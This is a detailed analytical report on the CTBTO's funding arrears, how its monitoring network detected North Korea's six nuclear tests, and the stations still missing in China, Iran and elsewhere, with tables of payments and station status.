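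In *Less testing was a choice. So is the future*, an article for the International Day against Nuclear Tests, Floyd asked governments for sustained support "in word and in funding", adding that such a precise instrument "does not maintain itself". *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (The Brussels Times, August 2026) also reported that funding problems threatened the monitoring.

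### Who pays late, and what happens to them

By the end of 2024, the commission had collected 95.4 per cent of that year's dollar contributions and 93.4 per cent of its euro contributions. By the end of 2025, it had collected 84.3 and 83.5 per cent of the contributions for that year. If contributions were meant to cover the whole budget, about $12.8 million and €9.5 million for 2025 were still unpaid.

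CTBTO's *Status of Assessed Contributions* (2026) lists the states that had paid their contributions for 2025 by 31 December 2025. Of the 187 signatories at the time, 104 had paid in full, 20 had paid in part, and 63 had paid nothing. Even so, more than four fifths of the money had arrived, so the total depends much more on a few large payers than on the number of states that pay.

A state that is more than a year behind on its contributions loses its vote, unless the commission accepts that it could not pay for reasons beyond its control. Hiroshima for Peace, a project of Hiroshima Prefecture in Japan, says a state loses its vote only once it owes as much as its last two years' contributions, but the commission's own description is probably more reliable.

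Hiroshima for Peace reports that Brazil, Chile, Iran and Nigeria had lost their votes by the end of 2020. Mexico and South Africa had paid nothing that year, and South Korea had paid only part of its contribution. Of these seven states, only Iran had not ratified the treaty.

Losing its vote is a mild penalty for a state in arrears, because the commission aims to decide by consensus and a vote seldom matters much. The state can apparently keep using the data, since signatories have unconditional access.

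The table shows the six Annex 2 states that have signed the treaty but have no ratification in place.

| State | End of 2020 | End of 2023 | End of 2025 | 23 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Full | Full | Full | Part |
| Egypt | Full | Full | Full | Full |
| Iran | Vote suspended | No payment listed | No payment listed | No payment listed |
| Israel | Full | Full | Full | Full |
| Russia | Full | Full | Full | Part |
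| United States | Full | Full | Part | No payment listed |

Each column refers to that year's contribution. The figures for 2023 come from Hiroshima for Peace, and those for August 2026 come from CTBTO's *Status of Assessed Contributions* (2026). Russia was still a ratifying state in 2020, and it paid in full both before and after withdrawing its ratification.

### How the United States has paid

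Congress sets the American contribution each year in the foreign operations budget. The figures below are from Nikitin, in millions of dollars. The special contributions are extra US money for improving particular detection technologies.

| US fiscal years | Regular funding per year | Special contributions |
|---|---|---|
| 2002–2005 | 16.6 to 18.9 | None listed |
| 2006–2007 | 14.2, then 13.5 | None listed |
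| 2008–2009 | 23.8, then 25.0 | None listed |
| 2010–2012 | 30.0 to 33.0 | 7.5 in 2011 and 8.9 in 2012 |
| 2013–2016 | 30.3 to 31.3 | 7.1 in 2013, then 1.0 to 2.0 a year |

Over these 15 years, the regular funding totaled about $369 million and the special contributions about $28 million. All of it came after the Senate voted against ratification in 1999.

The drop in 2006 was deliberate. President George W. Bush's administration, which opposed the treaty, asked for only $14.35 million, about a quarter less than Congress had provided the year before. It seems to have wanted to pay only for the monitoring stations. Jeffrey Lewis, in *Bush Slashes CTBTO Contribution (Dumb Austerity Measure 1)*, objected that members can't choose which parts of the commission's budget to fund, and that more than 80 per cent of it already went to verification. A member that withholds money for the parts it dislikes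 falls behind on its share.

As a result, the United States had its voting rights in the commission suspended, according to the 2008 edition of the Congressional Research Service report. For the 2009 fiscal year, the administration requested even less for the monitoring, $9.9 million. The Senate's appropriations committee recommended $31.0 million, and Congress provided $25.0 million, about two and a half times the president's request.

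Under President Barack Obama, who supported ratification, funding rose and the special contributions began. The United States has also given equipment and services. It has contributed in kind to work on the xenon background and donated software to the data centre.

In early 2017 the first Trump administration said it would reduce or end funding for international organisations that did not substantially advance American foreign policy. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Support for the CTBTO Enhances U.S. and Global Security* warned that the commission might be among them. But the budget request a few months later included the full American contribution of $31.0 million, according to the association's *CTBTO Funding Included in State FY 2018 Budget Request*.

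US funding is less secure in Trump's second term. His administration proposed cutting the State Department and foreign operations budget by 41 per cent for the 2026 fiscal year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Department of State, Foreign Operations, and Related Programs*. The United States had paid only part of its 2025 contribution by the end of that year, and by 23 August 2026 it had paid nothing towards its 2026 contribution.

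The August figure is weak evidence of a refusal to pay, because the United States normally pays late. The commission's financial year starts in January, but the United States pays only once its own budget has become law. In late August 2016 it had no debts from earlier years but still owed $20.1 million of the $26.4 million due for that year. However, it had at least paid part of that year's bill by then.

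The shortfall at the end of 2025 is more worrying, since the United States had paid in full by the end of both 2020 and 2023. CTBTO's lists don't give amounts, so the US shortfall can only be estimated roughly. Between 2024 and 2025, the uncollected share of contributions grew by about 11 percentage points in dollars and 10 in euros. If the United States is still responsible for about 22 per cent of total contributions and paid in full in 2024, withholding about half of its 2025 contribution would explain the whole increase. Mexico was the only other large economy among the 20 partial payers.

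The commission has done better at collecting money than some other bodies. The United States paid the UN nothing in 2025, and in February 2026 it paid about $160 million of the nearly $4 billion it owed, according to the Associated Press's *US pays about $160 million of the nearly $4 billion it owes* (2026).

### Why pay for a treaty you have not ratified?

The resolution gives all signatories a legal duty to pay, which may explain why most of the large ones do. But that duty doesn't seem to have been decisive for Iran, which has been in arrears for years, or for the Bush administration, which openly chose which activities it would support.

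The American government gave a more practical reason. Its 2007 budget request said the money would help develop the monitoring system, "which supplements U.S. capabilities to detect nuclear explosions". The request also said that none of the money would go to activities unrelated to the monitoring system, because the administration was not seeking ratification. The first Trump administration also cited the stations' value to justify its request.

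A US vote at the UN supports this explanation. In December 2008 the United States cast the only vote against a General Assembly resolution urging states to sign and ratify the treaty, in a year when Congress had provided $23.8 million for the commission. Evidently a government can want the monitoring data without wanting the treaty. Some supporters of ratification made use of this in January 2008, when the former officials George Shultz, William Perry, Henry Kissinger and Sam Nunn urged Washington to support the monitoring system even before ratifying.

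Self-interest explains a large state's payments better than a small state's. A signatory gets the data whether or not it pays, so a small state could stop paying and lose very little. If the United States stopped, the commission would lose more than a fifth of its contributions, and the network might deteriorate. The United States is therefore paying to keep the system running, because its access to the data would be less useful if the stations began to fail.

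The other non-ratifying states' reasons for paying are less clear. When Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, Putin said it was mirroring the American position, which at the time included paying in full. Mirroring the United States would be reason enough for Russia to stay in the commission and keep paying, but it would also give Russia an excuse to stop if the United States did. Egypt and Israel had both paid in full at all four dates in the table, so they are willing to support the commission, but their payments do not show whether they value the data, the treaty or their seat in Vienna.

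Ratification would not necessarily make the funding more secure. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons enforces a treaty that has taken effect and that the United States has ratified. Yet in November 2026 it was missing a quarter of its $91 million annual budget and had used up an €8 million reserve, according to The Times of Israel's *Missing US payments leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (2026). As of October, the United States had paid only 20 per cent of its €17 million contribution. The organisation planned to pause operations in December and may have to suspend its work on destroying chemical weapons in Syria.

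## What did North Korea's nuclear tests show about the unfinished network?

On 3 October 2006 North Korea announced that it would test a nuclear weapon, and six days later it detonated one underground at Punggye-ri, in the north-east of the country. Only about 60 per cent of the monitoring stations were in use at the time. The CTBTO later called the explosion "an unplanned test of the reliability" of its verification system. North Korea tested again at the same site in 2009, 2013, twice in 2016 and in 2017, while engineers were still adding stations to the network.

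Most of the figures below for the first three tests come from CTBTO's *2013 DPRK Announced Nuclear Test* (2013). (DPRK abbreviates North Korea's official name.) Those for the later tests come mainly from CTBTO's *2016 DPRK Announced Nuclear Test* (2016), *September 2016 DPRK Nuclear Test* (2016) and *September 2017 DPRK Nuclear Test* (2017). The location uncertainty is the area of the ellipse in which analysts expect the explosion to lie. A dash means CTBTO's account of the test gives no figure.

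| Test | Magnitude (mb) | Seismic stations in the network | Stations that detected it | First automatic report | Location uncertainty | Radioactive xenon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2006 | 4.1 | 89 | 22 | Within 2 hours | 880 km² | One form, in Canada, after two weeks |
| May 2009 | 4.5 | 130 | 61 | After 90 minutes | 265 km² | None |
| February 2013 | 4.9 | 160 | 96 | After just over an hour | 181 km² | Two forms, in Japan and Russia, after about 55 days |
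| January 2016 | 4.85 | 149 | 77 | After about an hour | 214 km² | One form, in Japan, after six weeks; inconclusive |
| September 2016 | 5.1 | About 90 per cent of all facilities | Over 100 | — | — | — |
| September 2017 | 6.1 | 149 | 134 | After about an hour | 109 km² | None |

The later figure of 149 seismic stations covers only certified stations, which probably explains the drop from 160. The stations that detected the tests included two infrasound stations in 2013, and one infrasound and two hydroacoustic stations in 2017.

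### A better network or bigger explosions?

Far more stations detected the last test than the first, partly because the network had grown and partly because the explosion was much stronger. The share of seismic stations that detected each test rose from about 25 per cent in 2006 to 59 per cent in 2013 and 88 per cent in 2017. At the 2006 rate, about 32 of the 130 stations in 2009 would have detected the second test, but 61 did, so most of the increase between the first two tests came from the stronger signal. This calculation is rough, since some of the new stations may have been closer to North Korea or more sensitive than the old ones.

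The January 2016 test was almost exactly as strong as the one in 2013, so comparing them helps show whether the network had improved. The network located the 2016 test slightly less precisely, with data from fewer stations. Three more years of construction had apparently made little difference to how well it could locate an explosion of this size at this site.

The first reports became faster between 2006 and 2013. In 2006 they took almost two hours. In 2009, according to CTBTO's *2009 DPRK Announced Nuclear Test* (2009), governments received an automatic estimate of time, place and magnitude 90 minutes after the explosion, before North Korea had announced it. By 2013 the first reports took little more than an hour.

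Automatic location estimates also improved. For the 2006 test, the software's first ellipse covered 2,389 square kilometres, more than the 1,000 the treaty allows for an inspection, so analysts had to narrow it down. For the 2009 test, the first ellipse covered 860 square kilometres, partly because the signal was stronger.

### 2006: a small explosion and a partly built network

Magnitude 4.08 corresponds to about 320 tonnes of TNT under the hard-rock formula. *Current topics*, from Australia's foreign ministry (DFAT), also puts the yield below one kilotonne. The network had therefore detected an explosion well below the size it was designed for, with 60 per cent of its stations in use. Thirteen primary seismic stations recorded the explosion, ten more than the three required for the data centre's reviewed bulletin.

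The analysts' work was harder to repeat. They sent governments the reviewed bulletin on 11 October, within the time the treaty envisages, but only because managers took staff off other work. CTBTO acknowledged that the demonstration was valid only for "an exceptional circumstance". For the analysts, the test was one of more than a hundred events that day. North Korea had also announced its plan beforehand, although the software that produced the first list didn't depend on that warning.

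The search for radioactive traces began with the seismic results, which gave meteorologists the time and place they needed to calculate where the wind would carry any leaked gas. The nearest particle stations, at Takasaki and Okinawa in Japan and Sand Point in Alaska, found nothing relevant, even after laboratories remeasured their filters. Engineers had installed only ten of the 40 planned noble gas systems, all of them experimental, and the one at Ussuriysk in the Russian Far East was not running.

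CTBTO scientists describe a forecast that xenon-133 would reach Yellowknife in northern Canada, 7,500 kilometres away, on 22 October and peak there on the 23rd and 27th. The station measured raised levels on the 21st and 25th, with lower values in between. The two peaks were four days apart, as predicted, but both came two days early.

This match could not show when the gas had leaked, because the scientists got the same double peak when they assumed that it had escaped up to two days later. That suggests that mountain ranges in Alaska and northern Canada shaped the pattern. The scientists also traced the winds backwards to rule out known facilities closer to Yellowknife, and concluded that a one-kilotonne nuclear explosion in Korea was "the most realistic source scenario". CTBTO's *Detecting Nuclear Weapon Test Explosions*, a later overview, goes further and says that the xenon "confirmed"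 the test's nuclear nature.

A Swedish noble gas system outside the network also reported the test, according to *Innovative concept for a major breakthrough in atmospheric radioactive xenon detection*. Governments first received information from Yellowknife on 30 October, three weeks after the explosion.

### How analysts told the tests from earthquakes

In April 2002, the seismic array at Wonju in South Korea recorded a shallow magnitude 3.93 earthquake within 80 kilometres of the 2006 test. The waves from the two events crossed much the same rock, so differences between the recordings had to come mostly from the sources. The explosion began with a sudden, strong P-wave, followed by little S-wave energy and small surface waves. The earthquake started more weakly and had much more energy in the later waves. Analysts use this contrast to screen events recorded at regional distances.

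In 2009 two stations on the Japanese coast recorded S-waves only one fifth as strong as the P-waves. Gen Aoki of the Japan Meteorological Agency said this pattern was not impossible for a natural earthquake "but it would be very rare", Discover's *How Seismic and Radiation Monitoring Reveal North Korea's Nuclear Secrets* reported.

CTBTO's *Homing in on the event* (2009) notes that the signals from that test also had some earthquake-like features. An explosion cracks the surrounding rock and can release stress already stored in it, which produces S-waves. On the day of the test, CTBTO said it could confirm a man-made source only after also analysing data from the auxiliary stations.

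Earlier tests made later ones easier to recognise. Seismograms from January 2016 resembled those from 2013, and the University of Vienna (2016) found that temporary stations in Austria and Slovakia recorded strikingly similar signals from the two 2016 tests. When one station records nearly the same signal twice, the two sources were probably alike and close together. A first test at a new site would have no earlier record to compare it with.

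None of these methods can distinguish a nuclear explosion from a chemical one. Both push the rock outwards suddenly, and a seismometer records the push but not its cause. The CTBTO therefore said after the 2016 and 2017 tests that it could call an explosion nuclear only once a station had detected matching radioactivity in the air.

### 2009: clear seismic signals, no xenon

By May 2009 the network had 22 noble gas systems, some close to North Korea. The wind calculations predicted that xenon would reach stations in Japan, Russia or the Philippines within seven to nine days, but no station found any that analysts could attribute to the test. According to CTBTO's *Experts sure about nature of the DPRK event* (2009), experts inferred from this that less than a thousandth of the gas had escaped. No member state reported finding xenon from the test with its own equipment either.

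The Congressional Research Service's *North Korea's 2009 Nuclear Test* lists several possible reasons why no radioactive material was detected: lessons learned from the 2006 test or from American testing, a more powerful device, a leak too small to detect, or luck. It also mentions that the explosion may not have been nuclear. Three weeks after the test, the *Statement by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence* (2009) said only that North Korea had "probably" conducted a nuclear explosion, of a few kilotonnes.

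Paul Richards, a seismologist at Columbia University, considered it technically possible but highly implausible that North Korea had faked a nuclear test with chemical explosives. It would have had to place several thousand tonnes underground and fire them at the same instant, without anyone noticing the preparations. This argument is convincing for a large explosion but less so for a small one. Faking the 2006 test would have taken about 300 tonnes, the size at which states are asked to report ordinary chemical blasts under the treaty. Xenon evidence is therefore most valuable for small explosions.

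Inspectors would have had a much better chance than the stations of detecting radioactive gas from the tests. Xenon-133 in the soil above a nuclear explosion may remain detectable for up to 150 days, in concentrations far higher than those that reach stations abroad. Inspectors could also look for argon-37, a radioactive gas that the network's stations are not designed to detect. It forms when neutrons from the explosion strike calcium in the rock.

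### 2013: xenon after 55 days

A month after the February 2013 test, the CTBTO had again found no xenon it could link to the explosion. Between 7 and 9 April, three air samples at Takasaki, about 1,000 kilometres from the test site, contained two forms of radioactive xenon. Two samples taken at Ussuriysk a few days later contained lower levels.

The gas's age can be estimated from its ratio of xenon-131m to xenon-133, which rises over time because xenon-133 decays faster. Half of the xenon-133 decays in 5.25 days, and half of the xenon-131m in 11.84 days. After 55 days, about 1/1,400 of the original xenon-133 remains, compared with 1/25 of the xenon-131m. The ratio is then about 57 times as high as at the start, even without counting the new xenon that decaying iodine adds. CTBTO (2013) found that the samples were consistent with nuclear fission more than 50 days earlier.

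But reactors also run on fission. Mika Nikkinen, a CTBTO expert, said at the time that the gas could have come from a reactor under certain conditions, although he knew of no such release.

In *Source localisation and its uncertainty quantification after the third DPRK nuclear test* (2018), De Meutter, Camps and colleagues examined where the gas could have come from. They divided the map into cells and calculated how well a release from each cell would explain the measurements. To allow for errors in the weather data, they repeated this with 51 equally likely versions of the weather. The test site and a region near the border between China and Mongolia were both likely sources, though the results for the second region often differed between versions of the weather.

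Which region matched better depended on the weight given to weak readings, which may contain xenon from civilian plants. The border region matched better when weak readings counted heavily, while the test site matched better when strong readings were emphasised or most of the weak ones were set to zero. Three earlier studies using other methods had also identified the test site as a likely source. The winds alone would not settle where the gas came from, but together with the age of the gas and the seismic record, they make a strong case that it came from the test.

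### January 2016: a detection that proved nothing

Six weeks after the January 2016 test, five consecutive samples at Takasaki contained raised levels of xenon-133. In *Assessment of the announced North Korean nuclear test using long-range atmospheric transport*, De Meutter, Camps and colleagues (2017) found that no single civilian source operating normally could explain them, but a delayed leak from the test site could. They estimated a leak of about 6.8 × 10¹² becquerels. Allowing for 41 days of decay, this equals about 1.5 × 10¹⁵ becquerels at the time of the explosion, or roughly 1.3 per cent of the xenon-133 that a ten-kilotonne explosion would produce.

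This time the station detected no xenon-131m, which would have helped date the gas. That doesn't count against a nuclear test, because the expected concentrations were below what the station could detect. But xenon-133 alone is weak evidence, because in 2015 the same station had recorded six episodes of high xenon-133 that nobody could link to North Korea.

Even measurements of several xenon isotopes can mislead. Plants that make medical isotopes irradiate their material for only a few days, and if they release the xenon promptly, its mix of isotopes can resemble that from a nuclear explosion, according to *Medical isotope production, research reactors and their contribution*. In March 2016 the CTBTO described the measurements after North Korea's January test as inconclusive.

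By the CTBTO's own standard, its network produced good evidence of a nuclear explosion after the 2006 and 2013 tests, but not after those of 2009, January 2016 or 2017. The number of noble gas systems had grown from ten in 2006 to 30 in 2013, but more systems can't help if almost no gas escapes. Hardly anyone doubts that the other tests were nuclear, mainly because North Korea said they were and because the larger explosions would have been very hard to fake.

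### 2017: a collapse and a wide range of yields

The test of 3 September 2017 was so strong that 36 seismic stations contributed to the first automatic detection, but the early estimates of its magnitude and depth were rough. CTBTO (2017) listed a magnitude of 5.8 and a depth of 32 kilometres, far deeper than anyone can dig. Analysts later raised the magnitude to 6.1, which increases the yield estimated by the hard-rock formula from about 63 kilotonnes to 158.

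Other agencies measured different magnitudes. USGS's *M 6.3 Nuclear Explosion* (2017) reported a magnitude of 6.3, which would imply about 290 kilotonnes by the same formula, in which each additional tenth of a magnitude unit raises the estimate by about 36 per cent. Independent estimates ranged from 120 to 160 kilotonnes, while CTBTO, in an unusual step, gave a range of 100 to 600, as the American radio station KGOU reported.

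Most of this uncertainty would remain even with better seismometers, because seismologists can calibrate a site only with a recording of an explosion there whose yield they know independently, and North Korea has never provided one. This also affects estimates for the smaller tests. After the January 2016 test, Jeffrey Lewis suggested a yield of about ten kilotonnes but warned that the site was uncalibrated, according to the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Claims Hydrogen Bomb Test*. The hard-rock formula gives a yield of only about three kilotonnes for that test.

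Eight and a half minutes after the 2017 explosion, the software detected a second event at about the same place. It was two magnitude units smaller, about as strong as the 2006 test. Analysts soon established that it was not another explosion. By April 2018, CTBTO thought the evidence pointed to a cavity collapse. An underground nuclear explosion vaporises and melts the rock around it, leaving a cavity whose roof may later fall in. The network also recorded more than 30 smaller aftershocks in those months. The collapse might have opened a path for trapped gas to escape, but no station detected any.

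The collapse also bears on an old worry that a state could hide an explosion by setting it off just after an earthquake. The network picked out the magnitude 4 collapse eight and a half minutes after an event with ground motion a hundred times stronger. But someone trying to hide a test would choose a much shorter delay, and the collapse doesn't show how well the network would detect an explosion then.

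### How much came from other stations?

The network alone supplied quick warnings and locations precise enough for an inspection, but stations outside it often supplied more detail. The US Geological Survey located the 2017 explosion to within 1.4 kilometres, compared with 6.7 for the CTBTO, although the two figures may not use the same confidence level.

Researchers can use many more instruments close to the event. Zhao and colleagues studied the 2017 explosion and three later events with 255 stations from Chinese, Japanese and global research networks, according to the Seismological Society of America. Signals at distant stations are often too weak to locate events in such detail.

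National experts also draw conclusions that the commission's staff in Vienna are not allowed to draw. Ringdal and colleagues write that their institute, NORSAR, gave the Norwegian government an assessment of all six tests, with details that the secretariat has no mandate to provide. Another example is Australia's yield estimates for the 2013 test, which ranged from 3 to 13 kilotonnes, with 5 the most likely.

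American and academic services also detect large seismic events and publish the results, so the world would have learned of at least the larger explosions without the treaty's network. The network contributed most by measuring xenon and by giving every signatory the same evidence within hours.

### What the tests leave untested

The six tests showed that the network could detect and locate underground explosions at Punggye-ri, down to yields of a few hundred tonnes, even when it was far from complete. The results are harder to generalise to other places because all six tests took place at one site, with primary stations nearby in South Korea and Russia, and after 2006 everyone knew where to look. None took place in the atmosphere or under water, so they provide little evidence about the stations meant to detect such explosions.

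The CTBTO says only that it detected all of North Korea's *declared* tests. A small secret test that no station detected would not be counted, so a perfect record on declared tests cannot show how many undeclared ones the network would miss.

North Korea also made no known attempt to muffle the seismic signal. The formula gives a magnitude of 4.97 for a five-kilotonne explosion in hard rock. If firing the device in a large cavity reduced the ground motion tenfold, a figure chosen only for illustration, the magnitude would fall to 3.97, and an analyst who didn't know about the cavity would estimate 230 tonnes. That is less than half the 500 tonnes that Floyd says the network can detect anywhere in the world. Stations near North Korea might still record such an explosion, because the network detected the 2006 test, which was only slightly stronger. In a region with fewer stations, the explosion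 might go unrecorded, and even if it were recorded, analysts would have to distinguish it from many small earthquakes and mining blasts.

North Korea also announced each test, so governments never had to prove that it had tested a weapon while it denied doing so. A state that denied a small test could claim the seismic signals came from a chemical explosion. Xenon might disprove that, but the gas might never reach a station, and nobody can yet send inspectors to look for it at the site.

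## Which stations are missing, and what happens when states withhold data?

Even a complete network would struggle with a small, muffled test in a remote region, and this one still has gaps. At the end of 2025, 28 of its 321 stations had no certification, according to CTBTO:

| Technology | Certified | Installed, not certified | Under construction | First contract under negotiation | Not started | Planned total |
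|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary seismic | 45 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 50 |
| Auxiliary seismic | 110 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 120 |
| Hydroacoustic | 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| Infrasound | 54 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 60 |
| Radionuclide | 73 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 3 | 80 |
| **All stations** | **293** | **8** | **2** | **5** | **13** | **321** |

Noble gas systems, the equipment most likely to prove that an underground explosion was nuclear, are the least complete part of the network. Of the 40 planned, 32 were in place and 26 were certified, only one more than in March 2019. Fourteen of the 16 laboratories could analyse particles to the required standard, but only five could analyse noble gases to that standard.

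Since then, in February 2026, engineers installed an infrasound station at Palmer Station in Antarctica. CTBTO's *US nears IMS completion with Antarctic infrasound station* describes how a ten-person team crossed the Drake Passage in a 24-metre sailing boat and carried over 700 kilograms of batteries across the rocks by hand. The station already sends data, and once certified it will be the 39th and last American facility. The obstacles there were ice, distance and money, but most of the other gaps have political causes.

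### Who was supposed to host them

CTBTO's annual report doesn't name the uncertified stations, but most can be identified from CTBTO's *International Monitoring System* (2019), which gives the status of every facility on 27 March 2019. Several of the stations missing then have since been certified, including one in Guadeloupe that completed the French part of the network, according to CTBTO's *France becomes first Nuclear Weapons State to complete its IMS segment*. Removing these leaves 21 seismic and infrasound stations, which matches the 2025 totals. The obstacles in the last column are partly inferred.

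| Host | Missing seismic stations | Missing infrasound stations | Likely main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 4 auxiliary | 1 | Slow political approval |
| Iran | 2 auxiliary | 1 | Distrust of the network, and US export controls |
| Saudi Arabia | 1 primary, 1 auxiliary | 0 | Has not signed the treaty |
| Pakistan | 1 primary | 1 | Has not signed the treaty |
| None (places India gave up) | 1 primary, 1 auxiliary | 1 | No agreed site |
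| Egypt | 1 primary, 1 auxiliary | 0 | Politics (signed but not ratified) |
| Central African Republic | 1 primary | 1 | Armed conflict |
| Nepal | 1 auxiliary | 0 | Cost or terrain |
| United States | 0 | 1 | Antarctic logistics |

The missing radionuclide stations are harder to identify. Eight of the sites that had no certified station in 2019 may still lack one: one each in Argentina, Brazil, Ethiopia, Iran, Libya, South Africa and a British territory, and the fourth place India gave up. One of the eight has since been certified, so seven are still missing. The two missing laboratories are in Brazil and China.

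All seven auxiliary stations that have equipment but no certification are in China, Iran and Saudi Arabia. Running costs are a problem for poorer hosts, but politics probably matters more for these seven stations.

Sixteen of the 21 stations in the table belong to Annex 2 states without a ratification in place, counting India's three. But states that reject the treaty don't always reject its stations, as Israel and Russia show. Israel's two stations and its laboratory were already certified in 2019. Russia's last station, on Sakhalin island, was ready in August 2023, according to CTBTO's *Russia's last global monitoring system station installed, sending data*. Less than three months later, Putin signed the law withdrawing Russia's ratification. A senior Russian defence official nevertheless called the completed network "indisputable proof" of the country's commitment to non-proliferation,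 according to a Reuters report carried by WKZO.

Some gaps may persist despite diplomacy in Vienna. Pakistan has sent observers to the commission's meetings since 1998, but NTI reports that a CTBTO team first held a meeting inside the country only in May 2018. Neither of Pakistan's stations is certified. The commission cannot choose replacement sites for the four places India gave up, because states can't amend the treaty's list yet.

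*CTBT International Monitoring System (IMS) Reaches the Milestone of 300 Certified Facilities*, a conference abstract, says that the few remaining facilities "pose the most difficult logistical and political challenges". The network reached 300 in 2019 with the certification of a radionuclide station in Niger, an infrasound station in Argentina and a laboratory in South Africa.

### What a missing station does to coverage

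The map in CTBTO (2021) marks all 337 planned facilities by type but not by status, so the network looks more evenly spread than it is. The primary seismic gaps run from the Central African Republic through Egypt and Saudi Arabia to Pakistan and India. The infrasound gaps in Iran, Pakistan and India are next to one another, and Pakistan and India are nuclear-armed states that have never signed the treaty.

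A gap matters less when other instruments can record the same signal, and for seismic waves many usually can. On 5 October 2024, two earthquakes of magnitude 4.0 and 4.2 struck Iran, and CTBTO (2024) reported that analysts had data from more than 25 of its stations. Explosions of about 250 and 460 tonnes would produce the same magnitudes by the hard-rock formula. Losing one station out of 25 makes the location slightly less certain, especially if the others all lie on the same side of the event. National and academic seismometers can often fill in as well.

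Losing a station matters more when an event is very small. The reviewed bulletin requires detections from at least three primary stations, so if only three would have detected the event, losing any one of them keeps it out.

Infrasound has no comparable backup. *Overview of IMS infrasound station and engineering projects* (Marty, 2015) describes the treaty's network as the only worldwide infrasound network on the ground. Sixty stations spread evenly over the Earth would each cover about 8.5 million square kilometres and be roughly 2,900 kilometres apart. If one were missing, an explosion at its site would be about 2,900 kilometres from the nearest station. Winds high in the atmosphere also carry infrasound much further in some directions than in others, so the neighbouring stations may not be well placed to detect the explosion.

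A station can detect radioactive gas only if the wind carries the gas to it. Suppose xenon-133 drifts at 30 kilometres an hour over the site of a missing station, and the next station on its path is 3,000 kilometres away. The gas takes about four more days to get there. In that time, decay alone reduces the xenon-133 to about 58 per cent of its level at the first site, and mixing with clean air usually dilutes it far more. By then it may be indistinguishable from the xenon that reactors and isotope plants release.

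If three stations each have an independent 50 per cent chance of catching a plume, the chance that all three miss it is one in eight. Removing one station doubles that to one in four. With 26 certified noble gas systems instead of 40, each covers an average of about 20 million square kilometres instead of 13 million.

### China: equipment in place, certification pending

China signed the treaty on the day it opened for signature. Its first station, a radionuclide station in Lanzhou, was certified on 16 December 2016, according to CTBTO's *First station certified in China*. By then North Korea, China's neighbour, had conducted five nuclear tests. Four more Chinese stations were certified over the next year or so, and then progress almost stopped.

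| Status of China's 12 facilities | March 2019 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Certified | 5 | 6 |
| Installed, not certified | 5 | 4 |
| Under construction | 1 | 1 |
| Planned | 1 | 1 |

The only change in more than seven years is that the infrasound station in Kunming, which was already in place in 2019, was certified in 2025. CTBTO's *Country Profiles* describes the infrasound station in Beijing as under construction, as the 2019 list did.

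An installed station may send data before it is certified, as the one in Antarctica does. But according to CTBTO's *Beating snowstorms, Russia's last Primary Seismic station is installed* (2021), a station's data join those of the other certified facilities in the analysis once it is certified. So four seismic stations in Beijing, Kunming, Shanghai and Xi'an have been equipped for at least seven years without becoming a regular part of the system. China's certified stations have also been unreliable at times. During 2019 there were repeated reports that their transmissions to Vienna were blocked, although the transmissions later resumed.

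Engineering can't explain such a long wait, and several parts of the Chinese state seem to have a say. When Floyd visited from 20 to 25 October 2025, he met officials from the foreign and defence ministries, the earthquake administration and local governments, Global Times (2025) reported. He handed over the certificate for Kunming and, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, launched the certification of the Shanghai and Xi'an stations with a Chinese official. In August 2026, CTBTO still listed both stations as installed but not certified.

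China has shown other signs of cooperation. In 2025 the commission made maintenance visits to the radionuclide stations in Lanzhou and Guangzhou, and it had renovation projects under way at both of China's primary seismic stations. The commission did this work even though China has yet to conclude a facility agreement.

Finishing the Chinese stations may not do much to settle doubts about China's own test site at Lop Nor. The four uncertified seismic stations are all about 2,000 kilometres or more from the site, and seismometers across the border in Kazakhstan are much closer. In February 2026, US officials alleged that China had secretly carried out a nuclear test at Lop Nor on 22 June 2020. According to Law in Action's blog post *Can it Be An Earthquake?* (2026), the evidence was two small tremors, 12 seconds apart, that a seismic station in eastern Kazakhstan had recorded. An explosion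 followed by a collapsing cavity could produce that pattern, but so could two earthquakes.

### Iran: certified but silent

Iran's International Institute of Earthquake Engineering and Seismology built a primary seismic station 45 kilometres north-west of Tehran under a contract with the commission. According to CTBTO's *Six more IMS stations certified*, the station met all the specifications. It had been operating since December 2001, but CTBTO said that it stopped sending data at the end of January 2007. The Irish Times' *Iran denies breach of ban on nuclear testing* reported that Iran's representative in Vienna called this "erroneous" and said his country had always supplied data. The denial was a weak defence because anyone with access to the data could check it.

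After the CTBTO announced a new seismic station in Turkmenistan, close to the Iranian border, an Iranian official suggested that the station was meant to spy on Iran, according to a Reuters report carried by RFE/RL.

By 2018 Iran's government no longer claimed to be supplying data. A foreign ministry spokesman said that CTBTO had no "active center or monitoring equipment" in Iran and received no information from there, according to Financial Tribune's *Iran's Nuclear Activities Not Being Monitored by CTBTO*. He was responding to news that Washington had allowed a Maryland company to export satellite dishes and other communications equipment that CTBTO had requested for the Iranian stations. American law restricts exports to Iran that could have a military use, so the United States had to grant an exception to its sanctions before the stations could get equipment that would let other countries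 monitor Iran.

In March 2019, the CTBTO still counted the station near Tehran as certified. Certification therefore shows only that a station once met the specifications. A certified station may not be sending data today, so the figure of 293 certified stations overstates how many are working at any given time.

Without Iranian data, the network can still detect and locate fairly small events in Iran, as it did in October 2024. Confirming that an explosion was nuclear would be harder. The planned radionuclide station in Tehran, which should also have a noble gas system, did not exist in 2019 and is probably still missing.

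The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Iran's diplomats remained in the commission. On 9 March its delegation addressed Working Group B, thanked the staff and promised "full support and cooperation", according to *Iran Statement at 66th Working Group B of CTBTO* (2026), from Iran's mission to the UN in Vienna. That promise did not itself supply any data, and CTBTO's annual report names no Iranian station among those it visited, repaired or renovated in 2025. In April, amid fears about Iran, Floyd acknowledged that the network could not catch every test, according to Rudaw's *UN nuclear watchdog admits it can't catch every nuclear test*.

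### Stations in other conflict zones

Ukraine hosts one primary seismic station. It must be among the 45 certified at the end of 2025, because all five missing primary stations are elsewhere. But as the Iranian case shows, certification is not evidence that its data have reached Vienna throughout the war. Israel, also at war, hosts three facilities, all certified.

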